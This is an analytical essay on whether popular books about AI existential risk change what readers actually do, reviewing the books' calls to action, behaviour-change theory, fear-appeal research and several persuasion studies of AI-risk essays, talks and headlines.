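# Do popular books on AI risk change what readers do?

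## What the books ask of readers and what would show an effect

Popular books on AI risk describe for general readers the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. Most focus on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. The best known appeared between 2014 and 2026, and several of their authors want readers to write to legislators, donate, change careers, or create enough public pressure to halt the technology. A few readers probably change their behavior a great deal after reading these books, while most change little that anyone else could observe. This is an inference from indirect evidence, because no known study has assigned people to read a whole book on AI risk and then recorded what they did.

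### The books and their requests

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He uses the word to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, credits the book with first making the case to the public, but lists it among works for people who "want to get into the weeds". Bostrom's closing chapter suits those readers. He calls for strategic research and a community of capable people to do it, which leaves most lay readers without much to do.

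Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, aimed *Life 3.0* (2017) at a wider audience. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, describes the book in *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* as exploring scenarios from utopia to extinction, and Tegmark invites readers to join a conversation about which future they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for people with no background in the subject, but he mainly wants other AI researchers to redesign AI so that machines learn what people want by interacting with them. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is also about getting machines to do what people intend, and AISafety.info recommends it to readers with some interest in machine learning. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's future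 in *The Precipice* (2020). He gives individual readers plain advice about choosing a career, giving money and talking about the risks.

The demands in the two latest books are blunter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied advanced AI for more than two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. According to MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, one of the book's main goals was to start people talking: "Not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone."

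Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, that they want a long-lasting global ban on advanced AI development. Individual readers can't enact a ban, so MIRI asks them to urge their representatives to push for an international pause and to pledge to march in Washington. The organisers explain in *March to Stop Superintelligence* that they will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, since a small march could send the wrong message. The counter on the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. The release-day post also included smaller requests, such as buying the book in its first week (when sales count towards bestseller lists), reviewing it online and forming a reading group.

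Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) reached bookshops at the end of September. Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, writes in *Help me launch Obsolete* (2026) that he most wants to inform people who are new to the issue, "especially skeptics and lefties". He also hopes that people who already work on AI risk will learn from the book. It is about labour as much as extinction, and he argues that AI companies are trying to build a machine that produces labour itself and so makes everyone else redundant. He calls his position "reformer", and Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) quotes him explaining that AI's present harms and potential catastrophes have the same causes, including competitive pressure and concentrated power.

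Lovely's answer is to stop the project. He admits that he first looked for milder proposals that wouldn't get him "written off as naive", then decided that this was a way of not being serious. He writes that people in charge will not do what is needed "unless enough of us demand it of them." His model is the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with changing Ronald Reagan's position on arms control. The last chapter is titled "What Should the Rest of Us Do About It?" Around the launch, he mostly asked people to preorder the book, review it, criticise it in public and host a reading group. Visitors to AI Reform, a website tied to the book, are also invited to sign up for updates.

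### Awareness, belief, attitude, intention, conduct

A book could change any of five things in a reader. Awareness is having heard of the danger. Belief is thinking a claim about the danger is true, or giving that claim a probability. Attitude is how favourable or concerned the reader is about something, and researchers usually measure it on a survey scale. Intention is a stated plan to act. Conduct is what the reader observably does, such as writing to a legislator, donating, changing career or using AI differently.

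Suppose a woman who has already heard of the danger reads Yudkowsky and Soares. Her estimate of the chance of extinction rises from one in fifty to one in five, and on a survey she would move from "somewhat worried" to "very worried". She intends to write to her senator but never does. The book has changed her belief, attitude and intention without changing her behaviour. Psychologists call this common failure to act on intentions the intention–behaviour gap.

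Some cases are hard to classify. Filling in the march form is observable, so it counts as conduct, though it takes very little effort. The promise in the form, to travel to Washington if 99,999 other people will too, is an intention.

Conduct divides into four sorts:

- personal AI use: which tools a person uses, for what, and whether she pays for them
- civic action: writing to officials, marching, and persuading other people
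- giving: donations to organisations that work on the problem
- work or career: changing jobs, or choosing a field of study

MIRI mostly wants civic action from readers. MIRI's *Take Action*, an advice page that predates the book by about a year, gave starting conversations about the risk as its "primary call to action". It also named organisations that take donations or hire staff, and recommended work ranging from policy advocacy to information security. Neither that page nor the newer list of two requests mentions using AI less. A count of cancelled chatbot subscriptions would therefore measure a real change in behaviour that MIRI did not request.

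A book can also change what readers do in ways its authors wouldn't welcome. A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might quit her job to do research on AI alignment, which would be a very large change in behaviour. MIRI supports some such research, but warns that it often overlaps with work that makes AI more capable and can easily do more harm than good. Actions also need to be counted separately, because writing a letter takes half an hour and changing careers takes years. A single figure for "readers who took action" is of little use without that breakdown.

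### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Self-selection makes it hard to learn whether a book changes conduct by asking its readers what they have done since. People choose to read a book or attend a talk, so readers differ from non-readers before they begin. Lovely wrote *Obsolete* with sceptics in mind, for example, but he announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common topic, and told readers there that the launch depended above all on word of mouth "from people who already get it". Many early readers were therefore probably worried about AI, and perhaps already active, before they opened the book.

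One reader, Greg Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, says in a blurb on Lovely's website for *Obsolete* that the book "had a profound effect on me." In July 2026 he published two essays that the site lists among the book's press coverage, "Big Tech's War on Human Achievement" and "The End of Vocation". Publishing essays is something a reader does, but Conti is also an editor at large of *Compact*, which ran the first essay, and people in that position often write about AI without a book to prompt them. Measuring the book's effect on his writing would require knowing what he would have written in 2026 had he never read it.

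With many readers the same problem becomes arithmetic. Here is an invented example. Say that 100,000 people read a book on AI risk, and that over the next year 2% of them write to a legislator about AI. The publisher could truthfully announce 2,000 letters from readers. Now suppose that 1.7% of these same people would have written anyway, because they were already worried or because they are the sort of people who write to legislators. Then:

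- letters that readers wrote: 2% of 100,000 = 2,000
- letters they would have written without the book: 1.7% of 100,000 = 1,700
- letters that the book caused: 2,000 − 1,700 = 300

The effect is 0.3 percentage points, or one extra letter for every 333 readers. If all the readers were Americans writing to their own House member, that would be less than one extra letter per district.

The 1.7% of readers who would have written anyway is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same people not reading the book. The general public is a poor substitute. If only 0.2% of the public wrote such letters, comparing readers with the public would yield an estimated effect of 1,800 letters, six times the true figure.

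Surveys are also prone to the demand effect, in which respondents change their answers because they sense what the researcher or speaker hopes to hear. A volunteer who is given a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and asked a week later how worried she is about AI will have a fair idea which answer the researcher expects. Asking whether she has written to her senator gives slightly better evidence, and a copy of a letter she sent months later, with no researcher present, is much stronger evidence.

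One reason to expect a book to change what readers do comes from the information-deficit model, the view that people fail to act on a risk mainly because they lack information about it. MIRI comes close to this view in its release-day post, where it hopes that the world could take serious action if more people understood the actual state of affairs. The publisher's description of Lovely's *Obsolete* gives three reasons why the public lets the AI companies proceed: people don't know what is happening, don't believe it will work, or don't think they can stop it. Information about AI could fix the first and perhaps the second. It does much less for the third, because a person can understand neural networks and still think that writing to Congress is pointless.

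According to the information-deficit model, people fail to act because they know too little. A technical course teaches far more about AI than a popular book does, so if the model is right, researchers should find that people who take the course act more than people who read the book.

An experiment that tested this and the main question together is easy to describe. Researchers would recruit adults who do not work in AI and who agree beforehand to read or study whatever they receive. A lottery would then decide who gets a book on AI risk, who gets a book of similar length on an unrelated subject, and who gets a place on a technical course. Because chance alone makes the assignment, the three groups should be alike on average in their earlier worries, their politics and their habit of writing letters, and the group with the unrelated book supplies the missing 1.7%. A year later the researchers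 would collect records: copies of letters, donation receipts, job changes and, with permission, logs of AI use. A year is long enough for a burst of enthusiasm to fade and for a career change to get under way. (Bookshop buyers of *Obsolete* have had it for little more than two months, so nobody could yet have such results for them.)

The researchers would have to count everyone who received the AI book, including people who stopped reading early. If they dropped those people, they would be comparing the most interested members of one group with everyone in the other, which would reintroduce self-selection.

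Even this design would miss some of the effects the authors hope for. MIRI wants readers to talk to other people, but if a participant persuades a relative to write a letter, the trial would not count that letter as an effect of the book. If the relative is in the comparison group, the trial will understate the book's effect. Lovely's "wildest dream" is that *Obsolete* will do for AI what *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, did for environmentalism. A book might do that by reaching a handful of senators or editors, and a random sample of adults would almost certainly include none of them.

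The bigger obstacle is the number of people a trial would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.7% to 2%, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 32,000 people in each group. For a rise from 1.7% to 5%, they would need only about 460. A trial of ordinary size could therefore detect a dramatic effect on letter-writing, but would be unlikely to detect the effect of the invented book above. With 500 people per group, that book would produce about ten letters against eight or nine, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

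## Why learning of a danger may not lead to action

The woman in the earlier example read Yudkowsky and Soares, became very worried, meant to write to her senator and never did. Psychologists have studied people like her for about fifty years, though usually in research on smoking, exercise or vaccination rather than AI. In their theories, knowing about a danger is only one of several things a person needs to act, and a book on AI risk supplies some of the others poorly.

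### What a person needs before she acts

In the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in its best-known form in 1991, intention is the immediate cause of behaviour and depends on three things. The first is attitude, which is how good or bad a person thinks the action would be. The second is the social norm, which is her sense of whether people who matter to her would approve of the action and whether they do it themselves. The third is perceived control, which is her belief that she could do it if she tried.

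Whether a reader acts depends on her attitude towards the action rather than towards the danger. A book about AI may leave her terrified of superintelligence without changing her view that writing to a senator is a waste of time. If nobody she knows has ever written to a legislator, the social norm will also discourage her.

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, found an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and behaviour across 465 studies. Part of that correlation comes from people who intend to keep doing what they already do, and it falls to 0.22 once researchers control for past behaviour. The lower figure is the better guide for readers of AI risk books who intend to write to a legislator, since most would be doing so for the first time.

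Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, first published in 1975, describes how people respond to threats. A person who hears a warning judges both the threat (how bad it is, and how likely it is to reach her) and the remedy. Response efficacy is her belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is her belief that she can carry it out. She forms an intention to protect herself when she takes the threat seriously and trusts the remedy. The threat in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about as serious as a threat can be, because the harm is death and the victims include the reader. Self-efficacy is not much of an obstacle, because most adults can write a letter. Response efficacy is the larger obstacle, because readers may doubt that a letter would help.

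Kim Witte, a communication researcher, tried to explain what happens when the threat is high and the remedy looks hopeless. Her extended parallel process model, from *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), builds on an older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. The model runs in two steps:

1. The person judges the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
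2. If the threat frightens her, she judges whether she can do anything about it. If she thinks she can, she sets about reducing the danger. If she thinks she can't, she sets about reducing the fear, by avoiding the subject, rejecting the message or telling herself it is exaggerated.

A reader of a book on AI risk might control her fear by giving up partway through or deciding that its authors are cranks. Either response would make her feel better without reducing the danger.

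### How far behaviour follows intention

*Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, strengthened the treated group's intentions, and then measured what both groups did. Unlike correlations, such experiments can show whether a change in intention causes a change in behaviour. Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but did more than only about 64% of them.

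Even this probably overstates a book's effect. Webb and Sheeran chose experiments that had changed intentions, and many attempts at persuasion change them less. Conner and Norman cite a separate meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which 70 interventions raised intentions by an average of only 0.34. Changed intentions may not account for all of the 0.36, either. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions, and behaviour still rose by 0.20 in those. Some treatments evidently work in other ways, such as by giving people confidence.

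The gap is wider for some behaviours. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and exercise by 0.15. Across Webb and Sheeran's collection, people followed their intentions more closely when they had more control over the behaviour and when researchers checked within about 11 weeks. Writing one letter is within most readers' control, but a campaign for an AI treaty would take years, and the finding about time suggests that readers' intentions would fade over that time.

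### Does frightening people backfire?

The evidence that fear makes people disengage is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. People who dislike alarming books often cite something like Witte's model to support it.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages did better by *d* = 0.29 on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 when the message included an efficacy statement (an assurance that the remedy works, that the recipient can manage it, or both) and 0.21 when it didn't. The assurance seems to help, but messages without it still had a positive effect. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, very frightening messages did no worse than moderately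 frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues also looked for circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and found none.

They also found that messages stressing only how terrible the harm would be did not reliably change behaviour, but those that also stressed the recipient's own risk did. The average effect was twice as large for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, as for things they must keep doing (0.43 against 0.21), so it should be larger for writing a letter or signing a pledge than for years of activism.

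Critics reply that most of these experiments are a poor test. In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argue that frightening people rarely changes their behaviour, and that people who feel unable to cope react defensively. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Threatening communication*, three of the same researchers, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). This is a small sample, and under low efficacy threat had no effect rather than backfiring.

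Warnings sometimes appear to backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. That was an effect on belief, and there is little evidence on whether frightening messages make people more or less likely to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour, and in that one the fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

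On balance, frightening people does not seem to make them less likely to act as a general rule. There are two reasons to hesitate before applying this to AI. First, participants in an experiment generally sit through the whole message, while someone reading at home can close the book, so laboratory studies may miss the avoidance that Witte described. Second, a message about smoking or dental hygiene can leave out the efficacy statement because nearly everyone already believes that quitting or flossing works, but few people already believe that letters about superintelligence do.

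Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to examine separately the effects of telling people that an action works and telling them that they can do it. They counted only intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages that said the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that said nothing about it. Telling people they were capable of the action made almost no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without). Most of these contrasts are between different studies, so something else about the messages could explain them. If the results hold for AI, a closing chapter that describes a time when letters to senators worked would be more effective than one that explains how easy they are to write.

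About 80% of the messages concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 for environmental and social problems, the category most like AI because one person's action barely affects the outcome. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect of 0.24 for a similar category. Fear may change people's opinions about shared problems more than it changes their behavior, although each figure is based on little more than a dozen samples.

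Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 1.7% of readers would write to a legislator anyway. By a rough conversion, an effect of 0.31, the average across all of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons, would raise that to about 2.9%, and an effect of 0.06 to about 1.9%.

### Nobody can make AI safe alone

A seat belt protects the driver who wears it, whatever other drivers do. But a treaty that prevents superintelligence from causing extinction protects everyone, including people who did nothing to support it, and if the treaty fails, the people who wrote letters die too. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if enough people contributed, but each person does better by leaving the work to others. Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

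Whether a letter supporting a treaty is worth half an hour depends on whose lives the reader counts. Suppose that a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and that one more letter raises the chance of a treaty by one in a billion. The letter then reduces the reader's own risk of death by one in ten billion, which doesn't justify the half hour. But across about eight billion people, it saves 0.8 of a life on average. A purely selfish reader therefore has little reason to write, while a reader who cares about strangers and believes these invented figures has a strong reason to. If the second reader still doesn't write, the cause is more likely to be low response efficacy, since a chance of one in a billion feels like no chance at all.

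The need for an international agreement can make a reader's own action seem even less likely to matter. She has to persuade her representative, who has to persuade a majority of colleagues, who have to persuade a president, who has to reach terms with other governments, including China's. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single country that kept building advanced AI could undo everyone else's restraint. The reader might think each step quite possible but, after multiplying the odds together, still do nothing.

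For a book that calls for a treaty, the theories predict a large rise in worry and a small rise in political action. Most of the action should come from readers who have some reason to think their actions matter, such as journalists, congressional staff or members of groups that are already campaigning. Other readers may choose something within their control that they can see they have completed, such as cancelling a chatbot subscription, even though it does little to bring about a treaty.

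Authors can try to build collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed where one person can't, as Lovely does with the example of the Nuclear Freeze. MIRI's march pledge removes a narrower obstacle, the risk of turning up in Washington with only a few hundred others, because people promise to march only if 100,000 others do. But it doesn't remove the temptation to stay home and let the others march.

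### Plans and stories

Some readers who intend to act forget or never find the right moment. For them, psychologists recommend implementation intentions, Peter Gollwitzer's term for plans of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". For example, a reader who thinks "I should write to my senator" could plan instead, "When I have finished breakfast on Saturday, I will open my senator's contact page and send this letter." Breakfast then serves as a reminder, and she has already decided what to do.

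Such a plan is of little use to someone who doesn't want to write. In the meta-analysis of 70 interventions, planning techniques raised intentions by only 0.10, compared with 0.35 for persuasion. Planning techniques are meant to help people act on intentions they already have, and experiments on petitions and letters can test whether they do so in politics.

Narrative persuasion affects whether readers believe in a danger, which comes before deciding whether to act on it. Readers absorbed in a story tend to argue less with its claims, and they may come to care about what happens to the people in it. Yudkowsky and Soares devote the middle part of their book to a story about an AI named Sable that escapes human control. The story could well persuade people who would skim an argument about training methods.

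A story about extinction may not get readers to write letters. In the studies that Conner and Norman review, how pleasant or unpleasant people expect an act to be predicts changes in their behaviour better than how useful they think it is. Stories can influence feelings, but a story about extinction gives readers feelings about AI rather than about writing letters. A story about an ordinary person who went to a town-hall meeting, found it less awkward than she feared and changed her congressman's mind would address how readers feel about acting, though it would probably be duller to read.

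### Nine buyers in a thousand

Here is the whole path from bookshop to action, with invented numbers. Half of the people who buy a book on AI risk finish it. Of those, 30% come round to its argument. Of the people who come round, 30% form an intention to do something, and 20% of those do it:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 9

Although none of these percentages is extreme, only 9 in 1,000 buyers act because of the book. The last column of the table shows how many would act if the share at that step alone rose by ten percentage points.

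| Step | Share who get through | Left from 1,000 buyers | Number who act if this share rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the book | 50% | 500 | 10.8 |
| Come round to its argument | 30% | 150 | 12 |
| Intend to act | 30% | 45 | 12 |
| Act | 20% | 9 | 13.5 |

Because the shares at each step multiply, a ten-point gain adds the most readers who act when it comes at the step with the lowest share. Authors put most of their effort into the first two steps, getting buyers to finish the book and agree with it, through clearer explanations and better stories. If all 1,000 buyers did both, 300 would intend to act and 60 would act. The other 940 would be informed and convinced but inactive, which is a problem for the information-deficit model because it assumes that people fail to act for lack of information.

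A better last chapter could help with the later steps. Evidence that public pressure has changed policy before, or that people like the reader are already involved, might lead more readers to intend to act. For the final step, readers need one specific request, a letter they can adapt and a time to send it. All of this would fit in a few pages, whereas another chapter of argument might make some readers stop before the end.

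The steps aren't really independent. A more frightening book might convince more people but leave them feeling more helpless, and a smaller request would raise the last percentage, but the action would be less useful. The chain also leaves out buyers who were already convinced, some of whom would have acted without the book. If 1.7% of buyers would have written a letter anyway and the book adds nine more per thousand, the total is 2.6%. A trial would need about 4,100 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

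## Tests of AI-risk essays, arguments and talks

Nobody has run the trial described above, but researchers have run cheaper tests, in which people read an essay, watched a news clip or listened to a talk about AI risk and then said what they thought. The results mostly concern whether people were persuaded by the argument, which is the second step from buying a book to acting on it. People became more persuaded, usually by a small amount, but hardly any researchers have checked what they did next.

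### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience had the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what audience members believed before and after the event.

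Attendees answered anonymously through a link. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was the smallest rise possible with ranges this wide.

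The share of people who were "very" or "completely" confident in their answers also rose, from 17% to 28%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
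|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all.)

Before the talk, familiarity made no clear difference to people's estimates, so the newcomers' larger rise isn't explained by a lower starting point. Afterwards, those who knew least tended to give the highest estimates, perhaps because they had the most to learn. They had also met fewer objections, so their new estimates may be the most likely to fall later. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

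Another problem with the table is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk might well have decided in hindsight that they had known only "a little", and that alone would produce some of the pattern.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from that of answering the same question twice in an evening. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high. The audience had chosen to attend, and 93% of those who answered both surveys already agreed before the talk that the risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report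 higher estimates, which anonymity reduces but doesn't remove.

Nobody asked the audience what they had done about AI or planned to do. Almost all of them already thought the danger deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, so it would have been useful to know how many had ever written to a legislator. Because the answers were anonymous, it is now very hard to find out whether those who moved up have behaved differently since.

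### Four essays and a placebo

Ten years earlier, in 2016, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander ran an experiment with a comparison group, which he reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He asked the blog's readers to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Birth dates are unrelated to opinions about AI, so this was nearly as good as random assignment. Four of the essays argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether the universe is a simulation, and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 70% of participants said they finished their essay.

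Concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays had about the same effect, and together they raised concern more than the placebo did, by a statistically significant margin. Readers' views on most of the individual claims also shifted slightly. For example, their rating of how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8. When Alexander surveyed people again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

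One of Alexander's readers objected in the comments that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second, so the whole rise might have come from people who disliked the subject dropping out. Alexander replied that the half-point rise took place within the first survey, before anyone could drop out. That answers the objection for the half-point rise but not for the two-thirds figure, because people whose concern had faded may have been less likely to take the second survey. Comparing essay readers with placebo readers helps only if the same sorts of people left both groups.

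Another reader suggested a demand effect, since participants could probably tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and some might have raised their scores out of politeness to a blogger they liked. Alexander replied that several placebo readers had written to ask what their essay had to do with AI risk, so they evidently hadn't recognized it as a placebo. He had also given the opening questions to only half the participants, so that the rest had no earlier score to improve on, and both halves changed in the same way. This second reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people can raise their scores to be polite without remembering an earlier one. Alexander hoped to ask everyone again after a year, when he expected them to have forgotten which essay they had read, but two readers told him they would remember.

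In the most damaging comment, a reader who went through the published data counted 50.4% of the placebo group as "persuaded", against 62% to 64% for the four AI essays. On that count, an essay about AI risk persuaded only about 13 more people in every hundred than an essay that made no case about AI risk. Answering questions about the danger may have been enough to persuade the others, but, as another commenter noted, Alexander had no group that read nothing, so he couldn't check. A third commenter thought the contents of the essays hardly mattered, since all four did equally well, and that reading anything on the subject had simply brought it to mind.

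The same tally makes the Harvard study harder to interpret. Only 5.5% of the placebo readers moved down, so their answers shifted upwards at least as lopsidedly as those of Soares's audience. A pattern like Harvard's can evidently appear even when people are given very little argument.

### Arguments, news and headlines

Members of the public who hadn't sought out the subject changed their views less. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total. People estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports that in the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage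 points.

One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from bottom for raising people's estimates, but third from top for how compelling people found it. A reader's description of a book as compelling may therefore be very weak evidence that it changed her mind.

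The first, smaller poll had the opposite result. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, often while saying that the argument was fairly compelling, and only seven raised them. AI Impacts eventually attributed this to the counterarguments printed under each argument. When the pollsters removed them, estimates rose on balance. This matters for books because readers later encounter counterarguments in hostile reviews and from sceptical friends. When Kestin put objections to Soares at Harvard, the audience still moved towards Soares's view, but he was there to reply. A commenter on the polls suggested printing a response under each counterargument, much as a book does when it answers its critics in advance.

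The argument from expert opinion performed worst, although campaigners use it constantly. Poll participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. Their own average estimate had started at 24%, so the figure may have reassured them.

News coverage had larger effects in tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023) reports on 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, who each read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles.

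The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023) describes a second round, with 350 Americans and seven news items. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and items from outlets that people trusted tended to have more effect. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, raised estimates of the chance of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. That is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on people who hadn't sought it out, and it happened two years before the book was published.

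Neither round had a comparison group, and one of the measures is unconvincing. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed events that could wipe out humanity, and in the first round an average of 40% added AI to the list or moved it up. Someone who has just read an article about AI wiping out humanity could do that without believing any of it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had the strongest design. The researchers ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to see five news headlines about extinction, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points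 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as critics often complain. If it did, a book on extinction might turn readers away from campaigns on bias or job losses. They found no consistent sign of distraction. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, a borderline result after correction. The larger third experiment found no such fall. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

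### How much people change, and which people

These studies use different scales, so the fourth column of the table gives each change as a share of the length of its scale, which allows a crude comparison.

| Source | What people saw or heard | Average change | Share of scale | Comparison group | Checked again later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | An hour-long event | 6.4 points of 100 | 6% | No | No |
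| Slate Star Codex | One long essay | 0.5, on 1 to 10 | 6% | Placebo essay | After a month |
| AI Impacts | One argument | 1.3 points of 100 | 1% | Control argument | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | One article or video | 6.8 points of 100 | 7% | No | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second round | One article or video | 0.7 to 1.5, on 0 to 10 | 7–15% | No | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | 0.25 to 0.28, on 1 to 5 | 6–7% | No headlines | No |

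An hour with one of the book's authors moved people about as far along the scale as five headlines did. The questions and audiences differ too much for a fair comparison, but the table shows little if any sign that longer exposure has a larger effect. Within its own tests, though, the Existential Risk Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more, with exceptions. Perhaps most of the effect comes in the first few minutes, or perhaps the scales register a small increase that follows any mention of the subject. Either way, multiplying an essay's effect by the number of chapters in a book is not a sound way to estimate the book's effect.

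Alexander's one-month follow-up is essentially the only evidence on how long the change lasts. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that concern rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale and later fell by about 0.2, leaving a gain of 0.3. If a reader decides in October to write to her senator when Congress takes up a bill the following spring, her concern would need to last several times as long as anyone has tracked it in a randomised test.

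On familiarity, the two studies that looked seem to disagree. Alexander concluded that people with only "a little familiarity" changed no more than anyone else, because their concern rose by 0.8 points against an average of 0.5. But that average includes them, and they made up 38% of the participants. The rise among everyone else must have been about:

(0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.3

The less familiar readers moved more than twice as far as the rest, much as at Harvard. Unlike the Harvard newcomers, they had started out less concerned and so had more room to rise. People who know more are not always calmer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least worried.

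If newcomers change most, a book persuades most when it reaches people who know little about AI risk, but the people likeliest to buy one already know a good deal. Newcomers are also becoming rarer. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI without prompting as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 34% by 2026 (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, 2026). An earlier post in the series, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, calls the method rough and says that some participants didn't take every question seriously. The upward trend is still clear enough, and it suggests that tests from 2016 or 2022 may overstate the effect the same essay or news clip would have now.

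### From belief towards action

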